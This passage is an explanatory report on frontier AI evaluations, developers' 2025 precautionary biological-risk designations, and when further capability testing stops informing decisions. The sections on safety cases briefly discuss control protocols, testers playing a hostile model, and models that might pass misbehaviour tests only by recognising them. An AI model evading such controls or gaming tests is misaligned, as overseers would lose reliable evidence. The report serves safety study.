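# Shifting evaluation effort once frontier models cross dangerous-capability thresholds

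## What do capability, propensity and safeguard evaluations measure?

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which testers give an AI system tasks or place it in a situation, record its behaviour and score the record. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run evaluations on their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some of these tests concern catastrophic harm, above all help with making biological weapons. For several years, the tests that mattered most for a release measured how much a model could do. In 2025, four developers stopped claiming that their strongest models lacked dangerous biological capability and began to rest their safety claims on safeguards. Evaluators then had to decide how to use their next month of testing, which depends on what the different tests can measure.

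### One payment system, three tests

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try hard to bring out its best performance. Suppose a company connects a model to its payment system so that the model can settle suppliers' invoices. The company might first want to know whether the model can send money to an account that nobody approved. To find out, testers build a dummy bank, tell the model outright to make such a transfer, give it good tools and clear instructions, and let it try many times.

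A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do, and how often, when it could act otherwise, rather than what it can do when asked. For example, testers can give a model ordinary invoice work and access to a transfer function, then count the runs in which it makes a payment nobody requested, perhaps because a bill falls due while the approver is on holiday.

A safeguard evaluation tests controls such as a spending limit, a second signature, and a program that checks for odd payments. The testers assume that a bad transfer will be attempted and try to get it past these controls, for instance by splitting a large sum into payments just under the limit. The result shows how well the controls prevent harm, including under deliberate attack.

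Some invented figures show how the results fit together. Say the model attempts an unapproved transfer in 3 of every 1,000 jobs, has the skill to complete 98% of those attempts, and the controls miss 2% of the transfers it could complete. The rate of bad payments per job is then

0.003 × 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.00006,

or about 59 in a million jobs. The multiplication is too neat. A more skilful model may also be better at getting past the controls, and a thief who takes over the account will order the transfer every time, whatever the model's own habits. But if the skill term is zero the whole product is zero, and nobody needs to measure the rest. A great deal of AI safety practice grew out of that fact.

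*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows from philosophy the definition that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The framework separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). A model that refuses a task or makes a low-effort attempt has performed badly, but its competence remains unknown.

Propensities need a different mathematical model from capabilities. In a standard capability model, taken from the statistics of exam questions, the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. More ability always raises that probability, but a stronger tendency often doesn't improve performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado et al., 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30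 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious chooser and a very reckless one both do worse than someone in between. The paper's model therefore gives each task a lower and an upper bound for the tendency instead of a single difficulty. In tests of four traits, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge, systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, when their propensities differed. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), provides material for measuring further traits. These traits are mild compared with deception or sabotage, which are much harder to elicit genuinely in a test.

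Propensity and safeguard evaluations overlap in one important area, refusals. When a model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, it shows a propensity that its developer also counts as a safeguard. In practice, the label depends on the test method. Counting refusals under ordinary questioning is closer to a propensity test, while hiring people to get past the refusals is a safeguard test.

### If the model can, then protect it

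Company safety frameworks tie these measurements to decisions. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, drawing on a proposal from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic (2026) later described the policy's principle as "if-then" commitments, under which the company must introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

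The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer sets in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lays out the procedure. Staff first check whether a new model is notably more capable than the last fully tested one. A model qualifies if it reflects a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in technique. Staff then map the ways someone could misuse it, run tests, try to draw out its best performance and forecast how far the results might rise before the next round. A model that is clearly below the threshold keeps the ordinary protections, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Otherwise the company moves to ASL-3, assesses whether those stronger safeguards work, and runs a further capability test to check that the model doesn't need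 ASL-4.

A model could trigger ASL-3 without conclusively failing a test. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic warned in a footnote that this could last for a substantial period. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, reports that the company has also treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. These precautionary designations complicate any statement that a given model "crossed" a threshold.

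Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluation starts with automated tests that have pre-set warning scores. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or expert probing, can follow. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the capability results and, for a model past the threshold, a separate report on the safeguards. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

The biological thresholds look like this. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

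| Level | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science degrees | Significant help to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons" | ASL-3 protections against misuse and against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams | Substantial uplift in weapons development, for example through novel designs | Anthropic expected to require ASL-4, which it had not yet specified |
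| OpenAI, High | "novice" actors, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | Strong security, and misuse safeguards before external release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody at all if the model works through connected tools | An expert can "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the model, once connected to tools and equipment, can run the whole cycle of engineering or synthesis by itself, for a biological threat that is either new or already regulated | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

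The High threshold concerns novices and known threats. A model can reach the Critical threshold in two ways, only one of which requires a novel threat. The other is being able to take an agent through the whole cycle with no human involved, even if that agent is already regulated.

None of these definitions includes a number that a test could measure. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level leaves open whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The objection is fair, because those are very different situations. Anthropic conceded in footnotes that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and it worked from a confidential list of worrying capabilities.

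Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has since replaced CBRN-3 with a threshold for "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production", restricted to weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For future capability levels, Anthropic has replaced fixed lists of controls, which it found too rigid, with a description of the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make.

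### Elicitation and uplift

The reliability of a capability test depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance through better prompts, extra training on the task, or scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and work in steps. Anthropic required its testers to assume that attackers might bypass the model's refusals or steal the model, and so to test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. Scores from these tests describe the model with its protections off, so they don't show whether the protections on the released product work.

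Elicitation can greatly change how capable a model appears in an evaluation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common class of software flaw. When another team put the same model inside a better scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Anthropic (2026) admitted in an October 2024 entry in its log of policy updates that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, although it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

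A model that completes a task has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right approach. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, and OpenAI likewise regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle for human misuse, where testers need only be better than attackers at extracting dangerous help. Testers have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training, but these disappear if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. Barnett and Thiergart also think it extremely likely that the evaluations of their time missed important threats or underestimated the models' capabilities.

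Biological thresholds add another difficulty because they concern what people can do with a model's help. Uplift is the extra success a person has at a task with the model, compared with other available resources. In another invented example, if 10 of 100 novices complete a procedure using the internet and 25 of 100 complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The measured uplift depends on the comparison chosen. Anthropic compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, for an attacker with funding, up to a year to spend and no initial expertise, and acknowledged that this comparison is hard to make in practice. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Even a perfect score on a biology quiz doesn't show how much the model's knowledge would help a novice do laboratory work.

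### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four groups. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause one given the measures around it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could do great harm but claims that it will behave well anyway. In a deference argument, the developer relies on credible AI advisers that vouch for the system.

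Up to 2024, developers relied on the argument that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. This argument needs only one kind of evidence. A model too weak to help a would-be poisoner doesn't need robust filters or safe propensities, so a team that had demonstrated this weakness could stop there. Capability tests became the centre of safety work because a low score was, in effect, the safety case. Under Anthropic's procedure, the assessment of ASL-3 safeguards began only once the capability test had failed to clear the model. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that until then "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy in the areas its framework tracked.

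The low scores did not last. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview was scoring 75% on the benchmark's questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against roughly 79% for human experts with internet access, according to Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

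The forecast was about right for biology. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and other developers made similar moves. It was too strong as a general forecast, because in February 2026 Anthropic still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below a threshold for automating AI research, though it conceded that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it.

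A developer that can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause a harm must instead argue that the harm won't happen, because safeguards prevent it, because the model isn't inclined to cause it, or both. Lawrence Chan of METR told the publication Transformer that this is a move from "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to a claim that it cannot do them while people are watching it very closely. Safeguard and propensity evaluations supply the evidence that the harm won't happen.

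Capability still matters, though. Control arguments often rest on exercises in which human testers play a hostile model and try to beat the protections. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that these exercises are reassuring only while the testers can think of attacks at least as good as the model's. On this view, control arguments will fail for sufficiently advanced systems, just as inability arguments did, and developers will have to rely on trustworthiness.

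Relying on trustworthiness is worrying because the methods for assessing it are the weakest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that the first safety cases would rest on inability, and found that control, trustworthiness and deference arguments all lacked well-established methods and real-world stress tests. Barnett and Thiergart went further, arguing that the field lacked even a theoretical approach to measuring the propensities of autonomous systems. A test that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave can reveal misbehaviour, but a model that passes may only have recognised the test. Chan answered "not at all" when Transformer asked whether the field was ready to rely on tests of countermeasures.

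## What did developers declare in 2025, and on what evidence?

The four announcements came within about three months. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections. On July 17 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind published its assessment of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on August 1. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not describe the model's biological abilities, or the safeguards it had added because of them, until August.

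None of the companies said that any of the four models had crossed the threshold for dangerous biological capability. "Crossed" would mean that a developer has positive evidence that its model can give the help the threshold describes. "May have crossed" is weaker and means that some evidence suggests this but is inconclusive. "Cannot rule out" is weaker still, since it describes the limits of the developer's tests, and a developer could truthfully say it of a model that nobody had tested.

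The exact positions appear in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). (A system card or model card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities and risks.)

| Model | Threshold at issue | What the developer asserted | What it left open |
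|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | CBRN-3 | It "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" | Whether the ordinary ASL-2 protections would have been enough |
| ChatGPT agent | High | Earlier models were "already on the cusp", and small gains can add up to a crossing | Whether the model could meaningfully help a novice, for which OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN Uplift Level 1 | The model had reached an early-warning line below the threshold | Whether it had reached the threshold itself |
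| Grok 4 | None named | The model's biology skills exceed expert baselines | Whether that amounts to crossing anything |

### How Anthropic decided on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had partly decided how to protect Opus 4 before the test results came in. It had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below CBRN-3 for ordinary protections, but had noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It then resolved to put the stronger protections on its next top model, which was Opus 4, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and expected to need practice with them.

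The test results are in the system card that Opus 4 shares with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model. Anthropic divides the tests into "rule-out" and "rule-in" evaluations. If a model does badly enough on a rule-out test, Anthropic concludes that it is below the threshold. A rule-in test sets a higher standard, and a model that meets it has probably crossed the threshold. Most of the tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests typically need trials with people and are much harder to run.

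Anthropic did run one trial with people. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported uplift as the ratio of each Claude group's score to the control score.

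| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Up to 2.8× is acceptable; 5× or more is a significant added risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Bioweapons knowledge, 33 questions | Better than experts on at least 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on practical laboratory problems | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
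| Evading the screening of DNA orders | One workable design that also evades several screening methods | None | None |

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was below the 2.8× threshold, so on a literal reading it passed the planning trial, but Anthropic considered the result too close to the threshold to rule out ASL-3. Both scores had a margin of ±13 percentage points, which supports that caution. If Opus 4's score is at the bottom of its range and the control score at the top, the uplift is 50/38, or 1.3×. If the reverse is true, it is 76/12, or 6.3×. Neither extreme is likely, but groups of 8 to 10 people were too small to show reliably which side of 2.8× the model was on.

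No model could have reached the upper line of 5×, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4×. On this ratio, the trial could clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model had crossed the line. Anthropic offered an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the gap between the two scores, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible gap was 0.75. Anthropic had taken these lines from its analysis of real-world threats and applied them to a written exercise, which it considered a much weaker proxy.

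The strongest evidence that Opus 4 had dangerous capabilities came from the first of two virology tasks, which tested whether a model with tools could complete the steps of acquiring a pathogen. Opus 4's best score in five attempts was above the rule-in threshold. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the model over three days, noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

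Other results suggested the opposite. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the knowledge questions than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten experts on 18 of them, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Every participant in the planning trial made critical errors. The specialists found that both new models made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

"Cannot rule out" fairly describes this mixture. Anthropic was also unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and used a probabilistic model for its best estimate. It confidently ruled out the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic said in its announcement that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

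The decision on Sonnet 4 is harder to explain. The model scored above the rule-out line on both virology tasks, which put it in a middle zone where Anthropic's procedure called for additional evaluation. Anthropic released it under ASL-2, on the grounds that it was below the rule-in line and clearly weaker than Opus 4 in the other tests. The planning trial supports this, but its participants had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable. The decision may well have been right, but it rested on judgement about mixed results, as did the opposite decision about Opus 4.

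### What a precautionary designation leaves out

Anthropic found that the closer models get to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether they have crossed it. A precautionary designation lets a company apply the protections and release the model while that work continues. If the company was too careful, the main consequences are that it spent extra money and computing power and its filters blocked some legitimate biology questions.

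The designation reveals little about the model, though. A developer that sees a 5% chance that its model has crossed the threshold and one that sees a 60% chance can both say they cannot rule it out, and they would apply the same protections. An outsider could not tell the two apart from the designation, and none of the four companies published a probability.

### ChatGPT agent and the o3 problem

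ChatGPT agent can do lengthy web research, operate a browser and run code. It belongs to the same family as o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and rated below High, so comparing the two models is the obvious way to look for what justified the new label.

Most of the written tests showed little difference between models. OpenAI gave a version of the agent without safety training 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, and it scored no higher than earlier models. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the human average of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent outscored every other model tested but fell below the 42% median of 19 scientists with PhDs. A third test covered knowledge that people normally pick up only by doing the work. Every model beat the 63% scored by a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none reached the experts'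 consensus score of 80%.

Outside experts at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that writes several of these tests, saw more of a change. They found the agent roughly level with o3 on most tasks but better at finding and combining many sources, which they thought would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. The agent answered 4 of 10 very hard questions correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio had chosen questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong, so the result shows where the new tools help but is little evidence of overall strength. SecureBio also tried 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually failed, and the agent failed them too.

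OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought the agent would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. They said an undergraduate would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and that the agent's wrong details could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The High threshold is about novices, so this is evidence of substantial uplift for a somewhat different group, although the experts did worry about a resourceful novice who persisted.

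AI Lab Watch observed at the time that ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI labeled the two models differently despite their similar scores, explaining that recent gains might each look minor but can together take a model over the threshold.

That is a sensible policy for future models. If models improve in small steps, the first to cross the threshold will barely differ from the one before it, and a company that waits for a jump may never declare a crossing. But the argument casts doubt on the earlier decision about o3. If o3 was on the cusp, OpenAI had little basis for confidence that it was below the threshold, and the July results don't differ enough to justify placing the two models on opposite sides of it. AI Lab Watch also pointed out that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI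 had never explained why this wasn't meaningful uplift.

### Google DeepMind's two lines and xAI's missing one

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold below each one to warn that a model is getting close. It judged that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1, the critical level for a model that can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. It wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level too, and that it needed more evaluation.

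A model can reach the alert threshold and still be below the critical level. Google DeepMind had already found this for cyberattacks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Deep Think. Press coverage can confuse the two. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model "has crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas" and "may have reached" the alert threshold, but only the alert threshold had certainly been reached.

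Google DeepMind's evidence was mostly expert opinion. Deep Think scored higher than its predecessors on three sets of multiple-choice questions, and its longer answers were often more detailed, but it did not consistently get through all the difficult steps of an attack. The company gave most weight to an exercise in which 8 internal and 7 external experts worked through attack scenarios from the position of someone with few resources, then estimated how much the model would raise the chance of success. Their estimates of the chance without the model varied, but they saw substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. The company published no figures for these estimates.

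It also did not report a controlled trial with people. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven AI companies, only Anthropic had reported one.

xAI gave the least information at first. In mid-July Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that the model had come out without the customary system card. When the card did appear, the biology scores were high. Grok 4 scored 47% on BioLP-Bench, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, against 38.4% for human experts. On the VCT it scored 60% through xAI's developer interface and 71% in the consumer product, against 22.1% for experts. xAI used only the text questions, so the comparison with humans is inexact, but a gap that large is unlikely to come from the missing pictures alone.

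xAI attributed its new filters to these "strong dual-use biological capabilities". It did not connect the scores to a capability threshold, and it still assessed the overall risk of malicious use as low. In a framework published on the same day, xAI (2025) outlined quantitative thresholds that it "may utilize". One of these appears in an AI Lab Watch article, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*: a model with dangerous capabilities should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. That number limits how often the safeguards fail, and a model with any level of biological skill could meet it. Grok 4 therefore belongs with the other three because xAI responded in a similar way, even though the company never made a formal declaration.

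### Safeguards become load-bearing

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, brought the four announcements together that August in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). By his account, the companies had relied on the inability argument until May. By August, all four accepted that their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons.

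To claim that their models were safe, the companies now had to stop extremists from getting dangerous help through the companies' own products, and stop anyone from stealing the model weights and disabling the safeguards. If either protection failed, the companies could no longer argue that the model was too weak for the failure to matter.

Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent might have been below the threshold, in which case poor safeguards would have done little damage. That is a reason to worry less, but a developer can't use it in a safety case. Once a developer concedes that it can't rule out the capability, it has to defend the release as if the model had it.

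Stein-Perlman is harsher about the models that came just before, Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro. He writes that the companies claimed these models lacked dangerous capabilities and so didn't need robust safeguards, but "they certainly didn't show that". The companies' own reports largely support his criticism. Sonnet 4 was in the middle zone on both virology tasks. Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model with only ordinary protections, had already beaten the expert average on the VCT. OpenAI described its own previous models as borderline.

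Developers' earlier claims that their models lacked these capabilities may have been true, even though the evidence for them was thin. Outside testers had repeatedly found that Google DeepMind's models struggled to turn knowledge into complete, error-free protocols, and Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70× was well below 2.8×. But if Stein-Perlman is right, part of what changed in 2025 was the standard of proof, as companies stopped assuming that a model lacked a capability when the evidence was unclear. The dates of the declarations are then a poor guide to when models first became able to help a novice build a weapon.

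He did not think the new safety claims deserved much trust either. He found Anthropic's and OpenAI's evidence on blocking misuse decent but incomplete, Google DeepMind's almost absent and xAI's dubious. He considered misuse through the companies' products a relatively small problem, and worried more about stolen weights and models that pursue their own goals.

### The classification since then

OpenAI has kept its High designation and applied it to more models. In August 2025 it treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 system, as High in biology and chemistry, citing the precedent of ChatGPT agent. By July 2026, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the designation covered all three models in the GPT-5.6 family: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and least expensive.

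Anthropic released Opus 4.1 under the same protections in August 2025. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* first presents biological tests meant to rule out ASL-4, then lists the ASL-3 tests as "additional" evaluations. In September 2026 the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, the threshold that replaced CBRN-3 and covers non-novel weapons. A separate threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons.

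Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have reclassified a flagship model as below the lower biological threshold, although Anthropic had explicitly kept that option for Opus 4. xAI was still assessing chemical and biological capability in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), but it had never named a threshold for Grok 4 to cross. Google DeepMind's case is ambiguous because it never declared that Deep Think had reached the critical level, so finding a later model below that level would not withdraw an earlier declaration.

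## Why can another capability test stop being useful?

For Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, its *Risk Report* (2026) gives figures from the company's 2025 planning trial of Claude Opus 4 because the trial was not repeated. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 protections for every model of similar or greater general ability, and it uses cheaper automated tests to compare models. It keeps the expensive trials with people for models below the frontier, where it still has to choose between ASL-2 and ASL-3.

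Behind this policy is an argument with four premises:

1. The developer already handles the model as dangerous.
2. No capability result that it could realistically get would make it stop doing so.
3. A result that cannot change a decision has no value for that decision.
4. Results about the model's safeguards and behaviour can still change decisions.

If all four are true, the developer should spend the next month testing safeguards and the model's behaviour. Once a developer no longer argues that its model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, another capability score adds little to its safety case.

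A capability test can stop being useful because of saturation or decision irrelevance, which are easy to confuse. A test is saturated when models score so high that testers can't tell them apart. It is decision-irrelevant when, given the developer's situation, no result would change what the developer does, and this can happen even to an excellent test. Testers can fix saturation by writing harder questions, but that doesn't fix decision irrelevance.

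### When every model gets the answer right

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a version of the exam-question model that also gives each question a "discrimination", a, which sets how steeply the probability of a correct answer, P, rises with ability. One answer then carries this much information about the model's ability:

a²P(1 − P)

More information gives a more precise estimate of a model's ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct response, as the uncertainty about the response. This uncertainty is greatest when the model is equally likely to be right or wrong, and shrinks as either outcome becomes nearly certain.

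When a = 1, a question that the model answers correctly half the time provides 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of information. A question that it answers correctly 98% of the time provides 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, about a thirteenth as much. Testers would need about 13 of these easy questions to learn as much as they would from one well-matched question.

The scores also bunch together. An improvement that would raise a model's score from 50% to 67% on questions matched to its ability would raise it only from 98% to 99% on easy ones. On a 100-question test, that is one more correct answer, which a single mistake in the answer key could hide.

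A recent survey cited in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Even before a test saturates, many of its questions may add little information about a model's ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology, a small minority of questions provide most of the information about a typical model. However, the calculation can exaggerate the problem. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) finds that estimated information falls almost to zero for many questions, especially when comparing the weakest or the strongest models, but that most of this drop disappears once the calculation allows for uncertainty about each question's difficulty.

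Testers can partly address saturation by choosing each new question to suit the ability the model has shown so far, as some computerised school exams do. When Hofmann and colleagues tried this on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it gave steadier and more valid estimates than random selection, with a fiftieth of the questions. They tested fairly small models partway through training, and the method can't help once a model can reliably answer even the hardest questions in the set.

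Testers can also look at how a model reached its correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* simulated a saturated test by keeping only questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly. An AI judge then compared pairs of correct solutions. These comparisons predicted how 16 newer models would do on harder questions, with a squared error about 5.3 times smaller than predictions from the saturated scores alone.

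The method could distinguish two models with identical scores, which is impressive, but it was unreliable over time. In maths and science, it did no better than the saturated scores in four of the ten historical periods tested. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so the method failed when a new type of model arrived, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

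Saturation matters most when the developer still has a decision to make. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that the model could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

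The problem persisted in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident about an unreleased model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer showed gains. A harder capability test would be very useful, since Anthropic's safety claim about automated research still depended partly on what its models could not do.

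### An informative test with nothing to decide

In biology, a test can stop affecting decisions before models saturate it. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average. The test is not saturated, and a score near 50% is about as informative as a score can be if the questions are of similar difficulty. But Anthropic reports the score only to track the trend, because all its models in the comparison beat the experts. Opus 4.6 would have received the same ASL-3 protections if it had scored 40% or 60%.

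An invented example shows how a decent test can become worthless. A developer is about to release a model that might be able to help a novice make a weapon. If the model has that capability, releasing it without safeguards causes a loss of 100, on a scale that covers both harm and money. Safeguards cost 1 and prevent 90% of the loss.

| Choice | Cost if the model is capable | Cost if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
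| Release without safeguards | 100 | 0 |
| Release with safeguards | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the model is capable, the expected loss is 100p from releasing it without safeguards and 1 + 10p from releasing it with them. The safeguards are therefore worthwhile whenever 100p > 1 + 10p, which means whenever p is above 1/90, or about 1.1%.

Now the developer can run a capability test first. The test flags 90% of capable models (its sensitivity) and clears 70% of models that aren't capable (its specificity). Its value is how much seeing the result first lowers the expected cost. Before counting the cost of running the test, that value can't be negative, because the developer can always ignore the result.

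Suppose that p is 2% before the test. Of 1,000 models like this one, 20 would then be capable and 980 wouldn't. The test wrongly clears 2 of the 20 and correctly clears 686 of the 980. Only 0.29% of the 688 cleared models are capable, which is well below 1/90, so the developer releases them without safeguards. This saves 688 in safeguard costs and adds 2 × 90 = 180 in expected harm. The net gain is 508 over 1,000 models, so the test is worth about 0.51 per model.

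At a prior of 80%, the same test is useless because the developer would keep the safeguards whatever the result. Of the 1,000 models, 800 are now capable, and 80 of those test negative, along with 140 of the 200 that aren't capable. A model with a negative result therefore still has a 36% chance of being capable. Removing the safeguards from all 220 models that test negative would save 220 and add 80 × 90 = 7,200 in harm.

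The test could change the decision only if it almost never missed a capable model. With specificity still at 70%, it would have to miss fewer than 1.6 of the 800 capable models, which means a sensitivity above about 99.8%. Even a perfect test would be worth only 0.2, because it would spare the developer a loss of 1 only when the model isn't capable, which is a fifth of cases.

A sensitivity of 99.8% is very hard to defend. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out three conditions for a low score to show that a model lacks a capability. Testers must have considered every relevant route to harm, chosen practice tasks that any dangerous model could do, and drawn out the model's full ability. Suppose each condition holds with a probability of 97%, independently of the others, and any failure hides the capability. The sensitivity is then at most 91%. To reach 99.8%, each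 condition would have to hold with a probability above 99.9%.

Barnett and Thiergart think these assumptions might be justifiable for misuse by people, though often not yet, but they see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which had more than a hundred contributors, reaches the compatible judgement that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

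Google DeepMind has kept protections in place despite results that look like the negative one in the example. *BioTIER* (2026) notes that the company placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, but still deployed both with precautionary protections. The company may have had other reasons for keeping them, such as Gemini 3 Pro having reached the lower alert threshold.

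### Testing the safeguards instead

So far the developer has known that its safeguards prevent 90% of the loss. Suppose instead that they are equally likely to prevent 90% or 30%, and that the developer can repair them for 20 so that they certainly prevent 90%. The prior is still 80%, so the expected loss from an unprotected model is 80.

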